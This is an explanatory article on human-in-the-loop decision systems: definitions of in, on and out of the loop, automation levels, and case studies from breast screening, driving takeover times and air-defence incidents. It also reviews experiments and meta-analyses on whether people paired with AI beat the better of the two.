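# Human-in-the-loop decision systems and the case for keeping people involved until machine limits are understood

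## What is a human-in-the-loop system?

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine helps to make a decision, which takes effect only after a person has acted on it. The phrase comes from robotics and aviation. Weapons designers, doctors, lawyers and software companies have since adopted it, often to reassure people that a machine won't act alone. A person is instead *on* the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, and *out of* the loop when nobody can affect an individual decision before it takes effect.

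A breast-screening clinic might use software to score how suspicious each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks. If the clinic keeps a person in the loop, the software marks the suspicious areas, and a radiologist reads the image alongside the patient's history and decides whether to call her back for tests. The clinic sends no letter until the radiologist has signed off. If the clinic instead puts the radiologist on the loop, the software files its own result, and the letter goes out that evening unless the radiologist, who monitors the list, stops it. The clinic could also let the software close the case without human review.

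That last version now exists: in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that closes breast-screening cases without a radiologist, the world's first such clearance, as The Next Web reported in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The certificate covers only exams that the software classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads every other exam, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal, and European programmes read each one twice, so the software could save radiologists a lot of reading.

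One product therefore leaves people out of the loop for some scans and keeps them in it for others. The labels describe individual decisions, so there is often no single answer to whether a whole product "has a human in the loop".

### What the loop is

The loop in "human-in-the-loop" is a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, judging, acting and observing the result. A thermostat, for example, senses the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on or off, and then senses the resulting temperature. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied remotely operated machines, drew a circuit of sensors and actuators that can run by itself or include a human operator. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) reproduce his drawing in *Humanwashing* as possibly one of the earliest of its kind.

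"In the loop" also has an everyday meaning. Someone who keeps a colleague in the loop is passing on news, and normally expects the colleague to do nothing about it. Writers on automation switch between this meaning and the one about control. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only monitor, and researchers who use the term mostly mean the loop of information. A radiologist who signs two hundred reports an hour without opening the images is still in the control loop, because no report goes out unsigned, but has more or less left the information loop.

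Instead of relying on the spatial metaphor of "in" and "on" the loop, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop, which they call a gate. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed the decision, the person is on the loop, which they call a switch. The test also helps classify a supervisor who watches but never intervenes. If the rules require the supervisor's sign-off, the supervisor is a gate, however routine signing has become. Otherwise, the supervisor is not a gate, because the decision would have gone through anyway.

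Even with a clear test, the labels are coarse. Baum and Laux extend "on the loop" to people who review decisions afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, describes tutors who read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers, and classes this as a delayed form of being on the loop. But the students had already received those answers, so the tutors were out of the loop for them and could only improve later ones. Baum and Laux also count people who set limits in advance, such as someone who adjusts how sensitive a car's emergency brake is, although no driver could intervene in the braking itself. Vara also relies on advance settings, with a monitoring system that sets an operating point for each site and tracks changes in the X-ray equipment. All of this may be useful, but it doesn't let anyone stop a bad decision as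 it happens, so the narrower definition of "on the loop" is safer to use.

People in industry tend to treat the labels as points along a single path. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners took "in the loop" as today's default, and many expected a move to "on the loop" as confidence grew. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to see how to "incrementally release the human". For a defence contributor, national law ruled out that move for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do, because it requires human responsibility for them. But a single path doesn't account for cases where a person gives up one part of a job and keeps another.

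### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice of action they used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. In paraphrase:

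1. The machine gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The machine lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
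10. It decides and acts without reference to the person.

In every version of the screening clinic, a machine captures the image and a member of staff positions the patient. The software does much of the analysis, and small design choices matter here. Software that draws a box around a suspicious patch leaves the rest of the image in view, but software that drops low-scoring scans from the radiologist's worklist has already made part of the decision, even if the clinic calls this sorting. For the decision itself, the machine is at level 4 or 5 when a radiologist must sign, level 6 with the six o'clock letter, and level 7 or higher when Vara's software closes an exam. When the decision is carried out, a computer can send a letter by itself, but a biopsy needs people however much of the earlier work the clinic has automated.

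The stages also show differences that the scale misses. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes a skin-cancer tool that classes a picture of a lesion as benign or malignant. The doctor looks at both the picture and the classification before deciding. If the clinic showed the doctor only the classification, the tool would be at the same level on the scale and the doctor would still decide, but with almost nothing to base the decision on.

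Baum and Laux object for a different reason: the scale treats its steps as even, but the step from level 5 to level 6 is unlike the others. At level 5 the system needs a person's approval before it acts, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. If an emergency calls the radiologist away, the letter waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

It is less clear whether models of this kind predict anything. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that the models may not describe how operators of complex systems actually behave, and that researchers should move from constrained artificial tasks to real operating environments. The stages and levels are therefore useful for describing who does what, but it would be rash to use them to predict how a clinic's performance would differ between level 4 and level 6.

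### The joint cognitive system

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, a researcher at the engineering company Westinghouse, treated the person and the machine as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that perceives, judges and acts. He argued that designers shouldn't begin with questions like which stages to hand to the machine, and that they should judge the unit by its joint results. How the person and the machine fit together could matter as much as how good either was alone.

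Woods developed the idea using an imaginary "computer consultant" of the kind AI companies were then trying to sell. The user starts a session and enters the data the machine prompts for. The machine then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. Its designers focused on making the machine usually right, which left the user with the remaining jobs of supplying data and catching bad answers.

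The user is also responsible for the decision. Formally, the user has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its answer, and may never reject it if the penalty for a mistaken override is high enough. Other users find grounds to reject everything. Woods called this situation a responsibility/authority double-bind. When people refer a problem to a human specialist, they generally hand over both authority and responsibility. When they consult a computer, the machine in effect gets the authority but the user remains responsible. A radiologist could easily end up in this position. If a clinic investigates every dismissed flag that later proves to be a cancer, but never investigates a needless recall, its radiologists will learn to follow the flags.

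Woods borrowed another example from chip design, where a layout program would finish everything except five unconnected wires. The engineer who had to connect them did not know why the program had placed things as it had, and had to think through the entire problem again. The engineer formally had plenty of control, but it wasn't usable because the engineer had taken no part in the earlier work.

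Woods favoured treating a machine's output as evidence for the person to weigh. He based this partly on mathematical models in which an automated alarm makes a judgement and a busy person then checks it. The pair could do better or worse than the alarm alone, depending mainly on how readily the alarm went off and on the person's workload and way of monitoring. A biased alarm quickly lost its value as evidence, even if it was good at telling signal from noise. Woods also drew on studies of people who advised computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions the adviser took control, asked for specific facts and gave an answer, while in the better ones the two people worked out together what the problem was. Woods therefore liked the idea of machines that criticise a person's own plan, for instance by warning of a side effect or a missing precondition.

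This is fairly thin evidence, because the computer consultant was hypothetical and Woods left readers to judge how typical it was. But accept-or-reject screens like the consultant's are easy to find today. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* how these agents stop to ask their users for approval.

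The joint results of a person and a machine don't show whether the person can serve as a check on the machine. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. The radiologist with the original image could, but a surgeon who sees the boundaries of a tumour only because a computer projects them onto the tissue could not. Even if the surgeon and the computer work very well together, the surgeon is badly placed to notice when the projection is wrong.

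### Training a machine and deciding with it

Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" to describe people who supply the correct answers for the examples a system learns from. In one common method, active learning, the system repeatedly selects the examples it is most uncertain about for a person to label. Baum and Laux compare this annotator with a manager who can override a hiring recommendation. Both are called humans in the loop, but only the manager can change what happens to a particular applicant.

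The clinic may well have both kinds of people. Radiologists who outlined tumours on thousands of old scans helped build the software, but they have no say in decisions about current patients. Wilson and colleagues grant that the training process is a loop, since the machine's output goes to a person whose feedback goes back into the machine, but they add that nobody designed such loops to provide oversight. If a customer asks who checks the decisions, a company doesn't answer the question by pointing to its human labellers.

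A single click can serve both roles. Mitchell and colleagues trace today's usage to three sources: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. The user of an AI agent can do all three at once. Similarly, a radiologist's correction may protect the patient now and become a training example for the software months later. The debate over whether humans should stay involved until a machine's limits are understood is about the protective role.

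### "Humanwashing"

Wilson and colleagues modelled their title on "greenwashing". They complain that sellers and commentators mention a human in the loop to make a system look as good as possible, without disclosing what the person does or whether it makes any difference. They also see a legal incentive. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, attaches certain rights to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company that places a person somewhere in the process may escape the corresponding duties. Baum and Laux cite the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling, which narrowed this loophole a little by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

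Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. In a robot, sensor signals come from the same machine that receives the instructions, whereas a decision system draws on many sources and doesn't routinely return its outcome to them. Their argument fits clinical practice, where a radiologist who passes a scan as normal may learn of a missed tumour years later, or never. Baum and Laux would rather redefine the terms than abandon them, and their definitions seem useful for anyone who must tell one arrangement from another. But the definitions don't answer the main complaint, as they more or less concede, because someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking still counts as in the loop while overseeing nothing. They suspect that a well-prepared person on the loop, of the kind the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, may protect people better.

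Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human was there during training or during the decision, and then what effect the human has and what evidence shows it. How often people overrule the machine would be a start. For a live decision, these are the facts to ask for:

- What does the person see? A radiologist with the full image and the patient's history can disagree with the software for a reason. One who sees only a score can't.
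- How long do they have? This means the time for each case on an ordinary busy day, which may be much less than the procedure allows for.
- What can they change? Some can only accept or reject. Others can order another test, alter the software's threshold or take it out of service.
- What happens if they do nothing? Either the case waits for them, or the machine's decision goes ahead.

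## What does a person add when time is short and facts are uncertain?

A pilot whose engines have just failed has to decide immediately, with whatever information the cockpit still provides, whereas a radiologist who can't interpret a mammogram can order another scan and decide next week. In emergencies like the pilot's, a machine has the advantage of speed because it can calculate a response in milliseconds, but a person seems better placed to deal with uncertain facts because they may know something the machine doesn't.

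### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

Mary Cummings, an engineer who once flew fighter jets for the US Navy, makes the case for the person by sorting tasks according to the thinking they need. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, took three categories from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and added expertise at the top:

- **Skill** is practised, nearly automatic control, such as holding an aircraft at a set altitude and speed. The pilot compares the actual state with the intended one and corrects the difference.
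- **Rules** are stored procedures. When an engine light comes on, the pilot finds the right page of the manual and follows the steps. The hard part is often recognising which page applies, because one warning sound can stand for several faults.
- **Knowledge** means using a mental model to plan when no procedure settles the matter. The captain of US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines over New York in 2009, had to judge whether the aircraft could still reach an airport, and chose to land on the Hudson River.
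- **Expertise** comes from using that knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures has more of it than one who has flown the same hours without any.

Uncertainty tends to rise along the scale, and Cummings thinks the need for a person rises with it. She would automate skills wherever the sensors are reliable, and rules wherever engineers have tested them well. Further up the scale, she would use computers to filter and organise information for a person who makes the judgement. She went further at a 2018 workshop, saying that people must be in the loop when uncertainty is likely (National Academies, *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?*, 2018).

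The Hudson landing shows how people and computers can divide the work. The captain chose where to land while the flight computers trimmed the aircraft and calculated its best glide speed, which pilots find difficult to hold by hand. Cummings also cites an experiment in which one operator guided a team of search robots, and together they performed up to 50% better than the automation alone. A small drone experiment she described at the workshop was less encouraging. Supervising the drone through a computer helped operators in normal flight but could slow them down once a simulated accident made the situation uncertain, although they did no worse than with manual control.

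Some of this is now out of date. In 2014, Cummings considered knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise beyond computers for the time being, and her example of a recent breakthrough was a program that recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8% accuracy. The AI systems of 2026 routinely recognise everyday objects, and in fields such as mathematics and programming they solve problems that most specialists cannot. Vara's software, which closes some breast-screening cases without a radiologist, does work that ranked high on the scale in 2014. A task's place on the scale is therefore no longer a good guide to whether a person or a computer should do it.

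Cummings's points about sensors and uncertainty have held up better. Vara's certificate covers only exams that look clearly normal, which are the least uncertain. A route planner with no report of an accident will still send drivers into the queue, however good its algorithm is. Uncertainty makes the machine less reliable, but it makes a person the better choice only if the person has or can get information that the machine can't get. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots received false readings, couldn't work out what was happening, and crashed an aircraft that could still fly.

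Cummings's scale also leaves out time pressure. In *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership*, Jason Metcalfe and colleagues (2021) argue that the right partnership depends on the combination of how certain the information is, how much time is available, and how complex the task is. Emergency braking is usually a simple task with fairly certain information and almost no time, so the machine can act by itself. Planning treatment for a rare disease is complex and the information is uncertain, but a hospital has days to do it, so doctors can lead and use the machine to search and compare. The difficult combination is a complex task with uncertain information and very little time, as when a naval crew watches an unidentified aircraft approach. There is good reason to want a person involved then, but that person may be too slow or too rushed to help.

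These conditions also affect each other. Waiting often makes the facts clearer, so a driver who slows down in fog gains both time and certainty. But a designer can't tell from the scheme alone how many seconds are enough, because that depends on how people decide in a hurry.

### How experts decide in under a minute

In the standard theories of the 1980s, a decision maker lists the options, scores each one and picks the best. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied what people do when there is no time for this. They interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents, and identified 156 points at which the officer could have chosen differently. The officers decided in less than a minute at 78% of these points, and compared two or more options at fewer than 12%.

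At about four in five decision points, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what such situations called for. The interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves, because the officers didn't feel they had made a decision. Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. In later descriptions, the expert takes the first plausible action that comes to mind and imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, the expert does it. If not, the expert adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible action, and stops at the first one that will do.

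One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. The officer had no idea why, but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer put the decision down to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues give the plainer explanation that the heat, sound and water did not go together as they normally do.

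When a machine already handles ordinary cases well, the most useful thing an expert adds is probably noticing when the usual diagnosis doesn't fit. The officer didn't need a correct diagnosis to notice that the usual one no longer fit, and leaving the building was a safe response to not knowing what was wrong.

The study is limited because the interviewers relied on the officers' memories, sometimes of events more than five years old, and didn't set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. The officers also used recognition much less in unfamiliar situations. During an almost week-long fire at an oil pumping station, they debated many decisions in groups and eventually called in consultants.

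Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career documenting intuitive mistakes, agreed on two requirements for relying on this kind of intuition (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

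Nurses in neonatal intensive care had both usable cues and enough practice to learn them. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who went through past cases with them found cues that were missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A program built from the textbooks would have missed those cues. Stock pickers, by contrast, get plenty of practice but have almost no usable cues to learn from. Their experience mainly gives them confidence, which Kahneman and Klein consider an unreliable sign of accuracy in anyone.

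Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the examinations spread the disease and made the hunches come true. Even genuine experts are usually good at only some parts of their job. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and not realize it.

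Kahneman and Klein's argument creates a problem for Cummings. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared the judgements of professionals, mostly in medicine and psychology, with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, while the professionals did better in only 8. The formulas had their biggest advantage where the cues were weak and noisy, because they used those cues in the same way every time. If uncertainty alone called for a person, the professionals should have had the advantage there.

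The two views can be reconciled because "uncertainty" covers different situations. A bank can't tell which borrower will default, but it has thousands of similar past loans, and a formula makes good use of them. The fire officer had no such record of basement fires that looked like kitchen fires. Kahneman and Klein allow a formula to replace judgement only under demanding conditions, including a trustworthy list of variables, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. When these conditions fail, a person may add a great deal if they have learned from relevant experience. In a truly new situation, perhaps neither the person nor the formula is reliable.

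### The time budget

Even an excellent judgement is useless if it arrives too late. A person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and then do it, and the total must fit into the time the situation allows:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available*

Driving researchers have done more than most to measure how quickly people take over from a machine. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it signals the driver to take over, and the researchers time the response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average response took roughly 2.7 seconds, though averages from individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty.

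Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h asks the driver to take over because a truck has stopped 200 metres ahead. The car covers about 28 metres a second, so it will reach the truck in 7.2 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 55 metres, so it must begin within 5.2 seconds. A driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond has 2.5 seconds to spare, but one who takes 6 seconds hits the truck at about 63 km/h.

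Designing for the average driver would be a mistake. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the pooled figures are averages, and that collisions come from individual drivers who may have taken far longer. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average takeover time and its spread rise together, so conditions that slow drivers down also make them less predictable. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or other device, or looking at another task. They were faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. In a separate pooling of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, takeover alerts were associated with times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays with a further reduction of about 15%.

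The effect of urgency suggests that some slow drivers could have taken over faster but saw no need to. But the measured times may also overstate how ready drivers are. Many studies stop timing at the first physical response, such as a touch of the brake or wheel, and a driver can grab the wheel at once without knowing what is in the next lane. Martens and Zhang note that the pooled studies measured how quickly people took over, not how well. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, whereas a driver who has watched a car behave perfectly for months has probably lost some awareness of the road, which is part of the out-of-the-loop problem.

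Some tasks leave too little time for a person to act. Cummings puts the lag between brain and muscle at about half a second, not counting the time needed to think about an unfamiliar scene. Some fighter jets now pull up automatically when they are about to hit the ground, because the pilot may have only a second or two left to react or may be unconscious.

### Deciding in advance

A person who is too slow to act during an emergency can still decide beforehand how the machine should act. The main decisions are how strong the evidence must be before the machine acts, which actions it may take, and when it must stop. For example, engineers might let an emergency braking system brake but not swerve, and have it switch off if its sensors disagree for more than a moment.

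The threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the loss from ignoring a real danger, and *F* the loss from reacting to a false one. If reacting prevents the harm, waiting has an expected loss of *pM*, and reacting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. The machine should therefore react when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If hitting a pedestrian is fifty times as bad as braking hard for nothing, a self-driving car should brake once the probability of a real pedestrian passes 1/51, or about 2%. A machine can estimate that probability far faster than a person can, but it can't settle how bad each mistake is. People have to make that judgement, and they can do so before the car is on the road.

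Navies that use Aegis, the American shipboard system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire on them, already make some decisions before a mission. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission before each deployment. The board prepares packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can later activate. The crew can so spend days on a problem it would have only seconds to handle at sea, and can use what it knows about the region, the rules of engagement and the likely opponents.

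Once the captain activates a fully automatic package, a crew that has no time to intervene is out of the loop for the individual shot. The quality of the decision then depends on whether the board anticipated the right situations, and Feldman and colleagues warn that designers can't foresee them all. An opponent who learns the stop conditions may also try to trigger them. The method works best when the dangerous situations are few and familiar, as with a missile skimming the sea towards a ship. It is much harder to decide in advance how to respond to an aircraft that could be an airliner or a fighter.

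### Three air-defence cases

Crews have faced that kind of ambiguity while operating live weapons or when nuclear war was possible. Three well-known cases differ in whether the machine was right and in how people interpreted its output.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new and not fully trustworthy, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

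Rough arithmetic shows why this was good reasoning. If a real attack happens on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000, the odds after an alarm are 100 to 1 against an attack. If only one real attack in twenty would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms look small, the odds lengthen to about 2,000 to 1. These figures are invented, and Petrov remembered feeling only about 50% sure. But his expectation that a real attack would involve more than five missiles came from outside the satellite data. It also didn't depend on the kind of intuition that Klein studied, since nobody has practised recognising a real nuclear attack.

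On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the data from the ship's Aegis combat system were sound and showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting gunboats at the time, and the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw. Kahneman and Klein record that the Navy responded with a research programme on decision making under stress.

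In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile because its criteria were too broad, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew accepted the classification. They had no link to their headquarters, which might have given them information about the wider situation. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later described Patriot operations as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. Feldman and colleagues also list trust in the system among the causes.

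Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning system that was independent of the system itself. The crew of the *Vincennes* also brought in an outside belief, that Iran was attacking, but it was false and it overrode good data. The Patriot crews had little outside information, so their approval added almost nothing to the software's output. No general rule about trusting machines would have worked in all three cases. Always believing the instruments would have spared Flight 655, but it would have led Petrov to report a nuclear attack.

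These cases show that people can catch a machine's error, let it through, or make an error of their own, but not how often each happens. Historians and investigators remember them because they ended in disaster or came close, and nobody opens an inquiry when a crew correctly accepts a correct warning. It is also impossible to know what would have happened if Petrov, one link in a longer chain of command, had decided differently. His story rests largely on interviews he gave years later, whereas official inquiries examined the other two cases. It would be unwise to conclude from three such cases that people are, on balance, good or bad at this job.

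### AI advice against the clock

Researchers can use an experiment to count the ordinary decisions that inquiries leave out. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules, which were enough to work out the best medicine. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its recommendations alone would have scored an average of 0.70.

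One group of participants had no help. A second group saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle ("advice first"). A third saw them only after giving an answer, which they could then change ("advice second"). A fourth group got a random mixture. People under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per alien, which turned red when the time ran out.

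In their first experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was switched off, which made the timed and untimed periods harder to compare. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore did a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without. Overreliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant followed.

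| Help from the AI | Score: no timer / timer | Seconds per alien: no timer / timer | Overreliance: no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice second | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

The timer greatly lowered the scores of people working without an AI but had little effect on the scores of those who had one. At least when the AI's advice came first, though, the timer made people with an AI much quicker and led them to accept far more of the AI's mistakes. Feldman and colleagues had predicted something similar for weapons crews. They argued that if the right option is usually at the top of the machine's list, a hurried user starts picking the top option without evaluating it.

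Still, giving the advice first may have been better for this task. It took 14 seconds less per alien patient than giving the advice second, and the score was not significantly lower. Over 20 minutes, a person could treat about 29 patients instead of 22. If a single wrong prescription could kill, the extra mistakes copied from the AI would matter far more than the seven extra patients. Other evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider an answer.

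Participants varied widely around these averages. The half who overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without help, with and without timers, while the other half generally didn't. This is partly a result of how the groups were defined, since anyone who copies fewer wrong answers will tend to score better. But Swaroop and colleagues found much the same pattern when they sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and looked only at the last ten. Personality questionnaires were of little use for predicting who would overrely.

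It is unclear how far this carries over to an emergency room or a warship, because the participants were not experts, nobody's life was at stake, and the AI's explanations were easy to check. All the relevant facts were on the screen, so the participants could not use the kind of outside knowledge that helped Petrov and the fire officer. They could still check the machine's reasoning, and whether they did depended partly on when they saw its advice. In an exploratory analysis of the mixture group under time pressure, the people prone to overreliance scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first, and about 70% when they had to give their own answer before seeing it.

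## Do people and machines together beat the better of the two?

In the untimed part of the experiment with the sick aliens, people with the AI's advice scored higher than both the people without help and the AI alone. Researchers don't find this advantage on average, though many people expect it when they ask for a human in the loop.

### Augmentation and synergy

*Augmentation* means that a person and a machine together do better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that they do better than either one alone. A hospital that compares its doctors' accuracy before and after buying software is measuring only augmentation.

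Suppose a radiologist and a program each judge whether 100 difficult scans show a cancer:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Radiologist wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The radiologist is right 70 times and the program 80 times. They disagree on 30 scans, and the pair's score depends on how the radiologist settles those. A radiologist who could always tell which of them was right would bring the pair's score to 90. One who tossed a coin each time would get about 15 of the 30 right, for a score of about 75. That counts as augmentation because it beats the radiologist's 70, even though the choices are random. To achieve synergy, the radiologist must settle more than 20 of the 30 correctly, because always deferring to the program gets 20.

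More generally, let *m* be the share of cases where only the machine is right, and *h* the share where only the person is. If the machine is the stronger partner, the pair beats it only when the person decides more than *m* / (*m* + *h*) of these cases correctly. This threshold rises as the machine's advantage grows. Augmentation, meaning that the pair beats the person alone, is weak evidence that the person's judgement adds anything, because a much better machine will produce it even if the person decides by coin toss whether to follow its advice.

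### The average across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers. Many experiments had several conditions or measured several outcomes, so the total came to 370 effect sizes.

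Vaccaro and her colleagues measured synergy by comparing the pair's average score with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better in that experiment. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

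| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … when creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the person was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

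The average human-machine pair did clearly better than the person alone, but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. On the measures the researchers chose, using only the stronger partner would have given better results on average.

The result for creative work comes from only 34 effect sizes. It is good evidence that pairs do better at creating than at deciding, but not that they beat both partners at creating. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a text or making an image mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so each partner can do what suits it. In the decision experiments, the person and the AI usually both did the whole task, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate sub-tasks in advance. Human-in-the-loop systems like those in screening clinics are used for decisions, so the −0.27 is more relevant to them.

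These averages cover very different experiments, with participants ranging from doctors to online workers. About 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences rather than sampling noise. Journals also appeared to favour studies in which the pair beats the person, so the 0.64 may be too high. The synergy results showed no sign of this bias.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs of a person and an AI again did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). These results don't establish that pairs are getting worse, because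 the human checks on the agents' work were small and the interval for the new loss overlaps the old one. Splitting the task between the person and the AI was associated with better synergy, though this result was exploratory.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a score for the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the person improved or worsened the AI's performance.

### How a weaker judge drags down a stronger one

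Vaccaro and colleagues included work by researchers who asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers also ran the experiment with pictures of birds, keeping the screen layout, pool of participants and AI accuracy the same. With the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

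Vaccaro and her colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's when the two differ. Thomas Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

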